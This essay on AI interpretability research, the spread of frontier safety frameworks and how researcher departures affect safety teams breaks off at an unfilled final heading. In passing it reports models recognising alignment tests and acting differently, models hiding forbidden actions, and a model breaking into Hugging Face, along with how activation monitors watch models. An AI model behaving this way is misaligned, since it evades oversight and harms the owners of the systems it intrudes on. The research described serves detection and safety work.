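DeepMind's team had mostly judged its SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of features. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he learned little in the first half of 2024 because nobody knew what an improvement on that measure was worth. The team then looked for practical tasks on which SAEs could compete with simpler methods.

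Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described the result in March 2025, in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. Their task was to detect harmful user requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks. They expected SAEs to do well because a detector that relied on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, and so should cope better with unfamiliar requests.

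They trained their detectors on 4,046 requests, using activations from one layer of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They tested the detectors on 3,850 requests from other sources, with two jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some requests only looked harmful. For example, a user might ask the model to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters, which it could do without following the instruction.

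The simple method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight fitted to labelled examples and adds up the results. The score below is the chance that a detector rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Familiar kinds of request | New requests and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
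| Linear probe on activations rebuilt by the SAE | About 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower, or 0.039 after further training on chats |
| One SAE feature | Could not fit the training examples | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |

SAEs therefore did worst where the team had expected them to help most. One possible reason, based on the second row, is that the SAE loses some of the relevant information when it rebuilds the activations. Training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

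The SAEs did help the researchers find flaws in the data. A feature for question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar accidental differences before the main comparison. That also helped the linear probe, so the test probably understates what SAEs contributed.

A single task can't settle how useful SAEs are. "Harmful intent" may be too vague to match a few features, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail. Smith and colleagues did not think their result alone justified changing course, and they also relied on negative results from other projects. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE detectors on many datasets and found that they did not consistently beat simpler methods. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our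 Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes these findings as much more negative than the group's results a few months earlier. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both this study and the one by Smith and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent evidence. Other groups found similar problems when they used SAEs to steer models, remove knowledge from them and detect deception.

In an earlier, comparable test at Anthropic, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that SAEs did slightly better than linear probes at detecting requests that might misuse biology. Their method took each feature's highest value anywhere in the request, which helps if the evidence is scattered. DeepMind tried this too and gained little, perhaps because its model gathered the relevant information at the end of each request. Smith and colleagues add that, in Kantamneni's tests, this method did not consistently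 beat a probe that could weigh different parts of a text, and they suspect that such a probe would do well on their own task too. The labs' results differed only slightly, and they came from different tasks.

### Two changes of priority

DeepMind's team concluded that the field was "somewhat over invested in SAEs" and reduced its own work on them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., December 2025) announced a wider change. Instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole models, the team would choose a problem that matters for making advanced AI go well, find a task on today's models that tracks progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. Researchers could still follow their curiosity, but they would normally look for such a task after about two weeks and move on if they couldn't find one.

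Their main example was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misbehaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic computed the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and on one about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. The misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. SAE features worked no better than this simple subtraction, and the researchers understood very little about what else was happening in the model. Nanda and colleagues concluded that partial understanding can be enough to repair a broken safety test.

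A year later Anthropic made a similar change. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had historically tried to explain models fully by breaking them into components, but over the previous year had moved towards work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now prioritises catching misaligned reasoning that models don't write down, finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, and basic research on how models think and generalise.

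Lindsey's reasons come largely from changes in the models. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, so reading what it does write may soon miss more. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what they were "thinking" at the time. These reasons are close to DeepMind's, since *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had also argued that newer models show much more behaviour worth investigating.

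Anthropic still pursues the older aim. In August 2026, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) hoped to read a network as one reads a computer program. They explained that even with a perfect list of features, some strong connections between them would be useless or harmful because of superposition. They trained a one-layer model to study these connections, since removing them might reveal the circuits that matter. DeepMind's team now thinks most researchers should put this kind of work on tiny models second.

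### Separation or evidence

The timing suggests that the disagreement came more from experiments than from the researchers working at different labs. Nanda and his former colleagues worked on SAEs in parallel throughout 2024, and DeepMind changed direction only after its own tests went badly.

They also agree about much of the evidence. Nanda says that simpler tools work better when researchers already know which concept they want, but that SAEs are very good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. Some of Anthropic's better results fit that description. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user hinted at a harmful purpose. Its accuracy on 129 questions fell from 100% to 48.1%. They traced much of the fall to a single feature connected with refusal, and suppressing that feature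 raised accuracy to 93%.

Anthropic's researchers also report problems with SAEs. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features that both seemed to mean "green". Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass, but suppressing the other had no effect, because it concerned the codes that web designers use for colours. They then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out which of several similar features would affect an answer, and scored it on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5. When it saw the texts that activated each feature most, which researchers commonly use to name features, it scored 0.457, hardly better than chance. Showing it the later features that each one influenced improved the score to 0.381.

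The remaining disagreement is mostly about how long to wait for results. DeepMind's team wants even ambitious research to be validated on practical tasks, and it mainly wants work that will be useful within about ten years. No experiment can show that a method will never work, and Smith and colleagues admit that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that somebody will fix. The researchers' history probably matters here. Olah has been trying to read networks as programs since at least 2020, and a team he built was likely to wait longer. Because Nanda's team was at another company, it could stop earlier and say so publicly.

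The groups still use each other's results, so this is not fragmentation. DeepMind's leading example was an Anthropic experiment, and it scored its SAE features with a version of the method that Bills and colleagues had introduced at OpenAI. Anthropic based circuit tracing partly on transcoders, a relative of SAEs that Nanda had helped two outside researchers develop. The agenda has spread to both labs, and their disagreement has been useful because each can check the other's claims.

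People also keep moving between the groups and the institutions around them:

| Researcher | Earlier | Most recent affiliation found |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Olah | Google Brain, OpenAI | Anthropic (January 2026) |
| Jeff Wu | OpenAI | Anthropic (August 2026) |
| Dan Mossing | OpenAI | Anthropic (May 2026) |
| Nick Cammarata | OpenAI | Goodfire (November 2026) |
| Neel Nanda | Anthropic, then independent | Google DeepMind (December 2025) |
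| Bilal Chughtai | Apollo Research | Google DeepMind (December 2025) |
| Josh Engels | MIT | Google DeepMind (December 2025) |
| Subhash Kantamneni | MIT | Anthropic (May 2026) |

Engels and Kantamneni wrote the critical paper on SAE detectors together and then joined different labs. At Anthropic, Kantamneni helped to develop natural language autoencoders, which replace an SAE's long list of features with ordinary sentences. One copy of a model describes an activation, another reconstructs the activation from that description, and both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model internally treated the situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. Kantamneni may have brought some doubts about SAEs to Anthropic, although the team had many other reasons to want explanations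 in plain English.

Researchers from these groups also write together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) had co-authors at Anthropic, DeepMind, METR and several universities, and DeepMind's team cited its list of problems with SAEs when explaining its doubts about them. *Reverse engineering*, part of a yearly survey of safety research, lists a joint article on circuits whose authors include Lindsey from Anthropic, Nanda from DeepMind and Tom McGrath, who left DeepMind for Goodfire. The survey estimates that the subfield has the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers, few enough for many of them to know one another.

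### What needed people

The basic SAE method spread easily. Hoagy Cunningham, Lee Sharkey and others outside the big labs published SAE results on language models in 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic did. Within a year, OpenAI and DeepMind had each trained large collections of SAEs. A newcomer can now download DeepMind's collection, Gemma Scope, study it with TransformerLens and browse features on Neuronpedia, a public website. Callum McDougall wrote much of a free course that teaches these methods, and later joined Nanda's team.

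Labs also adopt outside improvements to their tools. In the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved an Anthropic tool that shows which concepts a model represents in its middle layers. They included a correction posted on LessWrong, an online forum, and released their own code.

Judgement about what to study and which results to believe has been harder to write down. When Olah's group moved from images to language, it had to replace most of its tools, but the researchers brought with them their confidence that the weights would make sense. Nanda learned this way of working at Anthropic and has passed it on largely through personal supervision. Anthropic and DeepMind also try to publish knowledge that would normally stay within a team. Since at least *Circuits Updates May 2023* (2023), Anthropic has published informal notes on findings too minor for a paper, and it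 now asks readers to treat such notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. DeepMind published its negative results in a similar collection, which also reports that several ways of training SAEs on chats made no noticeable difference.

Access to the largest models has spread least between labs. Anthropic's staff could change Sonnet 4.5's activations during an audit because they had the model's weights. An outsider with the same skill and software could not have done so. When Wu and Mossing moved to Anthropic, they kept their experience of interpreting GPT-4 but lost their internal access to the model.

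## How companies came to adopt similar safety frameworks

Companies publish their safety frameworks, so a rival can copy one without hiring anyone. This makes the frameworks a good test of whether ideas spread only when researchers move between companies. Two former OpenAI researchers, Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes, helped start the practice in 2023, and about a dozen companies have since adopted it.

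### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's rules on cyberattacks are a good example of how a framework links dangerous abilities to safeguards, because in 2026 one of the company's models reached the highest level for the first time.

1. *Threshold.* In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company describes a model at the "Critical" level as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.
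2. *Test.* OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached this level. After more tests, it confirmed this on 1 September.
3. *Safeguard.* Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the lower "High" level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development.
4. *Decision.* An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's leaders decide.

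In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it kept many Astra experiments on hold until it could move them to better isolated computers, and began to monitor all use of Astra with tools. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every word or part of a word and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If staff can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors.

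The framework depends on the company knowing what to test and when. Earlier that summer, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do.

### Christiano, Barnes and Anthropic

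Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center after leaving OpenAI. Barnes led its ARC Evals team, which tested models for dangerous abilities and became the independent nonprofit METR at the end of 2023.

*Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked companies to say in advance which abilities they could not yet handle safely, and to be ready to pause if a model developed them. For example, if a model could guide somebody through making a biological weapon, its developer would have to stop all users, including its own staff, from getting that help. The developer would also have to stop developing more models with such abilities unless it had enough security to prevent the model from being stolen. The paper credited Christiano with much of the content and design.

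Anthropic had published the first policy of this kind a week earlier, on 19 September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and required stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for originating the framework that inspired the policy and for helping to design its tests.

The best-supported explanation is therefore that Anthropic, the first company to adopt such a framework, got the idea from an outside evaluator. It must have learned much of the idea directly from the evaluator's team, because the team published its own explanation only later. Christiano and Dario Amodei had worked together on RLHF and debate at OpenAI, which may have helped. But Christiano and Barnes seem to have developed the policy idea after leaving OpenAI, rather than bringing it from there.

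### OpenAI, DeepMind and the Seoul commitments

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. Anthropic (2026) says its policy encouraged OpenAI and DeepMind to adopt similar policies. The order of events fits that claim, but governments were also asking for such policies. OpenAI had announced the framework that autumn in an update for the British government's AI Safety Summit, and Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had already discussed responsible scaling in a speech. Hiring explains little, since the first head of OpenAI's preparedness team, Aleksander Madry, came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, not Anthropic or ARC Evals.

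DeepMind became the third company with a framework on 17 May 2024. In May 2023, before any of these policies existed, Toby Shevlane and colleagues at DeepMind had published *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* with co-authors who included Christiano, Jack Clark of Anthropic and two people from OpenAI. They proposed testing models for dangerous abilities and using the results to decide whether to train or release them. The companies may have similar frameworks partly because their staff had worked out the basic idea together, without anyone changing jobs.

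Four days after DeepMind published its framework, Google and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set.

The Seoul commitments probably had the most effect on companies that had no framework yet. Three companies had published one before the summit, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve. OpenAI had less to do, since it had published its framework five months before Seoul and could point to it when it reported on its promises ahead of the Paris summit (OpenAI, 2025).

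California, New York and the European Union have since started to require companies to publish frameworks for catastrophic risks. These rules can affect which risks a company covers, as OpenAI's treatment of manipulation shows. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework and, as Fortune (2025) reported, said it would deal with the problem through its terms of service. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets Californian and European rules. This document includes harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the EU's code of practice lists for companies to assess. OpenAI had already considered the risk and dropped it, so the law explains its return much better than a new hire or a rival's example does.

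| Company | First version | Latest version found | Best-supported channel for the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 3.4 (July 2026) | Outside evaluator |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 2 (April 2025), with a revision promised in August 2026 | Government pressure and Anthropic's public example |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 3.1 (April 2026) | Shared research and government pressure |
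| Most later adopters | After May 2024 | Varies | Government pressure, through the Seoul commitments |

### Dylan Scandinaro at OpenAI

A hire could still change a framework that already exists. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI moved Madry to work on AI reasoning in 2024 and was advertising for a new head of preparedness in December 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI gave the job to Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic. Sam Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

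Scandinaro held the post for about five months. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeats a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denies this and says separate leaders for each type of risk now report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

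OpenAI did not publish a new version of the Preparedness Framework while Scandinaro was in charge of preparedness. It did publish the *Frontier Governance Framework* in that time, but presented it as a response to new laws. On 18 August, after he had changed jobs, OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. It gave the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's abilities as its reasons and did not mention him. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* added that OpenAI was working on a framework for the safety evidence it should have before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. OpenAI does not seem to have published the revised Preparedness Framework yet.

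Some of OpenAI's plans resemble Anthropic's current policy. Both companies now want a structured argument that a model is safe, called a safety case, and both want to monitor what AI systems do inside the company. But Anthropic published the relevant version of its policy in the same month that OpenAI announced Scandinaro's appointment, so anyone at OpenAI could have read it. Safety cases were also familiar from aviation, nuclear power, and Irving's work at the UK AI Security Institute.

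The summer's events are enough to explain why OpenAI decided to revise its framework. Scandinaro may have influenced how OpenAI tested Astra or how quickly it reacted, but outsiders probably wouldn't see that in a published policy. Five months is also a short time to rewrite a policy. The public record therefore shows that an experienced person moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, but not that he brought Anthropic's approach with him.

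### Andrea Vallone and rules for model behaviour

Companies also publish rules for how their models should treat people. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec, and Anthropic's are in a constitution that Joe Carlsmith joined the company to help write. Rules like these leave many hard cases to the judgement of the people who apply them.

Andrea Vallone spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded a research team called Model Policy and worked on GPT-4 and GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. In her last year there, she studied how a model should respond to people who rely on it too much emotionally or show early signs of mental distress. *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* (Field, 2026) quotes her as saying that the question had "almost no established precedents". If so, another company would have had little to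 copy, and hiring her could have been unusually useful.

The press reported in January 2026 that Vallone had joined Anthropic's alignment team. *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) presented this as another case of Anthropic drawing alignment researchers away from OpenAI. That may describe the hiring fairly, but it is not evidence that she changed Anthropic's rules. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude on 22 January, a week after reports of her move, probably too soon for her to have had much effect on it. No later change to the rules seems to be publicly credited to her.

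Comparing how Claude responds to distressed users before and after she arrived would be better evidence, but still hard to interpret, because every company had reasons to change its models at about the same time. Families have sued over suicides that followed conversations with chatbots, and the US Senate has held hearings.

### How alike the frameworks are

The frameworks share commitments as well as wording. In its comparison of the policies, METR lists commitments to stop development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready, to test models in ways that don't underestimate their abilities, and to repeat the tests on a schedule. Companies have also built some of the same safeguards. To meet its own policy, Anthropic developed classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it says some other companies now use similar ones.

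The thresholds are less alike. Anthropic and OpenAI both have one for AI that speeds up AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model can reach it by doubling the rate of progress, so that two years of normal progress happen in one. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical level is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep that up for several months. A model that tripled the pace of research could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold without meeting this part of OpenAI's.

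The companies also disagree about which threats to guard against. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard has to stop. DeepMind, by contrast, raised its security standard for misuse risks in April 2026 to include measures against insiders, according to the outside analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The analysis also criticizes DeepMind for still relying on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

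Companies with identical thresholds might still make different decisions, because the tests are often inconclusive. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily argue that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that a model would help somebody make a weapon. Laboratory trials could give better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic also found that some of its tests had left out basic ways to get a model's best performance, such as letting it reason before answering.

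The companies' promises have become more alike in a discouraging way, by depending more on what rivals do. In 2023, METR had suggested that a company might continue despite the danger if it believed rivals' progress was too risky to leave unanswered, as long as it told its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar measures. Two months later, OpenAI said it would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, also objected that OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

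Anthropic held out longer. It had promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026 it separated what it would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the latter on its own. It still promises to delay very capable models in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its close competitors can show that their own models are safe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Some safety researchers may have relied on them when deciding where to work.

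The companies therefore share the basic idea and not just its wording, but their tests and thresholds are more fragmented than shared. A company can learn very little about the safety of its own model from another company's finding that a model is safe enough. Outside evaluators may be better able than new hires to change this, since they can apply the same methods at several companies. METR is already among the groups assessing OpenAI's models from inside the company, and Anthropic's policy now requires outside experts to review some of its risk reports.

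## What happens to colleagues when a scientist leaves

Research on debate continued at DeepMind after Geoffrey Irving left, but it faded at OpenAI. Cases like these can't show how much a departure harms the work of the people who stay, because researchers often leave when their work has already lost support. If the team then publishes less, the lost support may explain both the departure and the decline. Economists have therefore studied losses of scientists that were unrelated to how the research was going, mostly early deaths and, in one case, a political purge.

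### Three studies of sudden loss

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examined 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They had coauthored papers with 5,267 other medical school faculty members. The study matched 96% of those coauthors with a similar scientist whose own eminent coauthor was still alive. It then compared how much the two groups published, giving more weight to papers in highly cited journals.

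Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-specific capital and innovation*, asked the same question about ordinary inventors, using American patent and tax records. They found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They paired each with a living inventor born in the same year who had applied for the same number of patents, and treated the living inventor as if they had died in the same year as their match. This gave them 14,150 people who had lost a co-inventor and 13,350 who had not. The two groups' earnings and patents followed similar paths before the death and diverged afterwards.

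In 1933 Germany's Nazi government passed a law that removed Jews and political opponents from public jobs, including university posts. Universities had dismissed 13 to 18% of their researchers by the end of 1934, according to *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (小野塚, 2012), a Japanese review of the research. One department could lose more than half of its academics while another at the same university lost nobody. Waldinger (2008), in *Peer Effects in Science*, used these differences to study the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed.

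| Event | Fall in collaborators' output | Effect on other colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of star life scientists | 8%, weighted by journal | Not measured |
| Deaths of inventors | 15% after eight years, weighted by citations | No sign of a wider effect in the firm |
| Dismissals from German universities | 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, for the loss of one coauthor of average quality | None, even when the lost colleague was outstanding |

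Each star had 47 of these coauthors on average, so an 8% loss for each adds up to roughly the output of four people. The co-inventors also earned about $7,000 a year less after eight years, or 4% of their income.

In both studies of deaths, the damage appeared slowly. The fall in output among the stars' coauthors became statistically clear only after three or four years and showed no sign of reversing. The coauthors probably still had unfinished papers, some of the star's last ideas to work through, and multi-year grants. Among inventors, the decline was more gradual in technologies where patents take longer to produce. AI researchers often finish a paper in months, so a loss might affect their work sooner.

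### Why collaborators matter more than neighbours

Waldinger found that scientists' output did not fall when they lost colleagues in their department, which seems at odds with the other results. This may be because people in the same department often work on unrelated problems. In an early draft of their paper, Azoulay and colleagues gave the example of a physiologist who studies how proteins move around inside cells. That scientist will closely follow others who work on the same problem, wherever they are, and may ignore most of physiology. Waldinger found that losing a coauthor did reduce a scientist's output, but losing other colleagues did not, even those in the same specialism.

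Jaravel and colleagues attribute the loss to team-specific capital, their term for skills and knowledge that are useful only with a particular partner. Two researchers who have run many experiments together may know how to divide a problem, which of each other's hunches to trust and what a terse comment on a graph means, but they can't use that knowledge with a new partner.

Jaravel and colleagues found that such partnerships grew more valuable with experience, which suggests that the pair learned to work well together rather than happening to suit each other from the start. A survivor can therefore build a new partnership, but it takes time. Most of the lost patents were ones the pair would have produced together, and the survivor's other patents fell by much less.

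When a star scientist dies, coauthors' output seems to fall for a different reason. The average coauthor had last published with the star nine years before the death, so most had no joint project to lose. Coauthors also published about 5% fewer papers without the star. Output did not fall significantly more for people who had written ten or more papers with the star than for those who had written one or two, although few people had written ten or more and the estimate for them is imprecise.

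Shared subject matter was more important. Coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost more than a tenth of their output on top of the 6.5% that the others lost. The fall also seemed larger when the star's work was highly cited, but not when the star was especially well funded. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had mainly lost a source of ideas. They found little evidence that stars had helped coauthors get grants, though they could not test whether stars had influenced journal editors.

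The leader of a safety agenda may be both a regular partner and a source of ideas, as Jan Leike was at OpenAI.

Junior researchers seem to be hurt most when a colleague leaves. A star's death had less effect on more experienced coauthors, and no detectable effect on those 25 years past their last degree. Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* reports that the quality of a department mattered greatly to its doctoral students, though it did not affect professors' output. The study of stars left out students and most other trainees, so it may understate the harm to a team of young researchers.

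### When the employer wants a replacement

Universities seldom reorganise a laboratory to finish a dead colleague's projects, but companies often have to. *Filling the Gap* (Poege, Gaessler and colleagues, 2022) studies this using German employment and patent records, comparing the collaborators of 845 inventors who died unexpectedly with the collaborators of similar inventors who did not.

Overall, the survivors produced moderately fewer patents, as in the American study. But those who worked for the same employer as the dead inventor showed no decline. They were also more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave. Poege and colleagues argue that the company needed someone to continue the work, and that the remaining collaborators, as the obvious candidates, could bargain for better conditions and more resources. The promotions came before any change in the number of patents, which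 suggests that the survivors did not earn them by becoming more productive.

Of these studies, this one is the closest to the case of an AI company. The extra resources are inferred, because its data cover patents, promotions and job changes but not budgets. The argument also assumes that the employer wants the projects to continue. A company that had lost interest in a safety agenda would have no gap to fill, and its remaining researchers would gain no bargaining power.

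Some people may be harder to replace because they joined early. In *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023) found that when an employee from a start-up's first year died, the company's revenue and employment were lower for at least ten years. The death of a later recruit had a small and temporary effect. Research teams differ from start-ups, but their first members may also be hard to replace if they know why the team chose its methods and which alternatives it had already tried.

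### Outsiders who enter the field

A scientist's death may help the field even if it hurts their collaborators. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. For each paper that one of these scientists had led in their last five years, they used keywords, titles and abstracts to find other articles on similar topics, and treated each small group of articles as a subfield. They compared 3,076 subfields that had lost an eminent scientist with 31,142 whose eminent scientists were still alive.

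After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers before the death. In a subfield with 100 papers a year, their output would fall from 11 to about 9, while other people's would rise from 89 to about 97. The total would grow by around 5%, although the estimate for the total is too imprecise to rule out no change.

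The new papers were unusually influential. People who had never worked with the star published about 38% more papers in the top 1% by citations, while the number in the bottom half hardly changed. Most of these authors had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took up its central questions, but drew on newer research from elsewhere and were less likely to build on the star's own papers.

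Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure, rather than because the stars were keeping them out. Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on the panels that judge federal grant applications, and only three had edited journals. Consistent with this explanation, outsiders' papers rose by 13% after the death of a star with above-average citations and by only about 4% after the death of other stars. Outsiders also seemed less willing to enter when the star's collaborators were a close group or had influence over funding, though the evidence for this is weaker.

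The gain to science as a whole is less clear. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their work in the subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. A dominant scientist can also help a new field, which needs shared methods before its results can accumulate.

Azoulay and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to research in companies. They expect insiders to take over more often where research needs expensive equipment. In AI safety, outsiders could therefore take over theoretical work on debate more easily than work that requires access to a company's largest models.

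### Knowledge that returns to the old lab

When people change jobs, their former colleagues can still use their new ideas. Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2006) studied American patents that inventors applied for in 1989 and 1990, after moving to a new place. According to Azoulay and colleagues' summary, these patents received 50% more citations from the inventor's previous location than they would have if the inventor had never lived there.

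The inventors had produced these patents after leaving, so people in their old locations were using new work. Agrawal and colleagues attributed this to friendships and working relationships that outlast a move. But a location contains many employers, so the extra citations did not necessarily come from the inventors' old firms. Corredoira and Rosenkopf studied individual semiconductor companies and found that they cited the new employers of people they had lost. Neel Nanda's team at DeepMind likewise still uses Anthropic's results.

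Poege and colleagues note that it is unclear how much a scientist's move reduces the knowledge available to former collaborators, since so much knowledge can pass between companies. This is one reason to be careful about assuming that a job change affects colleagues the way a death does.

### A safety team that loses its leader

Suppose that the leader of a ten-person safety team leaves for another lab and nothing else changes. These studies suggest the following predictions:

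1. The leader's close collaborators will publish less on the agenda, but probably by something like 5 to 15%. The fall may not show for a year or more, because they will first finish work that the leader helped to start.
2. Safety researchers elsewhere in the company who never worked with the leader will carry on much as before.
3. If the company still wants the agenda, it will promote one of the remaining collaborators, and the team's output may hardly fall at all.
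4. If the company brings in somebody from outside, the new leader will keep the main questions but change the methods.
5. The team will continue to use the leader's new work, as long as the leader's new employer publishes it.

Given these predictions, if a team stops publishing altogether within a year of losing its leader, the loss of one person's ideas is unlikely to be the main reason. The company may have cut the team's computing power or moved its members to other projects, or many of them may have left too.

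Colleagues often leave together. *Teams and Bankruptcy*, by Baghai, Silva and Ye, found that after a company went bankrupt, inventors who had worked together were likely to move to the same new firm, and those who did became more productive. Jaravel and colleagues likewise found that many inventor teams survived a change of employer. A group departure can hurt the lab far more than a leader's death would, though the research agenda as a whole may gain. If the leader died and each of the nine remaining researchers in the example produced 8% less, the team would lose the equivalent of about 0.7 of a researcher besides its leader. If the leader instead moved and recruited four of them, the team would lose four.

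A leader who changes labs also stays in the field. Outsiders entered the dead scientists' subfields partly because they no longer had to challenge a dominant figure, but someone who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic can be just as dominant afterwards. A move should therefore open the field to newcomers less than a death does, though it may give people at the old lab more freedom to try something different.

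Working for a competitor creates the opposite problem, because the leader is alive but can't discuss unpublished work with the old team. The German dismissals resemble this more closely than the deaths do, although persecution is very different from a new job. Most of the dismissed scientists soon emigrated, and 小野塚 reports that their joint work with those who stayed almost stopped. Waldinger's estimates of 13% and 16.5% may therefore be the better guide to what a close collaborator loses when two labs keep their research secret from each other. The estimates don't measure how the old employer will respond. It might fund the agenda more to keep up with its rival, or decide that the rival can now do the work instead.

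## OpenAI's safety teams after the departures of 2024 to 2026

The studies of scientists who died suggest that a safety team that loses its leader will publish a little less, starting a year or more later. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team within days of its two leaders' resignations in May 2024. Over the next two years it closed or merged several more safety teams, usually around the time their leaders left or changed jobs. Either these departures did far more damage than the studies suggest, or OpenAI's priorities had already changed and the departures were partly a result.

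| Date | Departure or closure | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever resign, and OpenAI closes Superalignment | John Schulman takes over alignment research |
| August 2024 | Schulman leaves for Anthropic | Other teams at OpenAI continue parts of it |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage resigns, and OpenAI closes AGI Readiness | Staff move to other teams |
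| February 2026 | OpenAI closes Mission Alignment | Its leader, Joshua Achiam, becomes "chief futurist" |
| July 2026 | Achiam resigns, and Johannes Heidecke leaves | Safety teams join research under Mia Glaese |
| October 2026 | David Robinson resigns | No team closes |

### Why people left and teams closed

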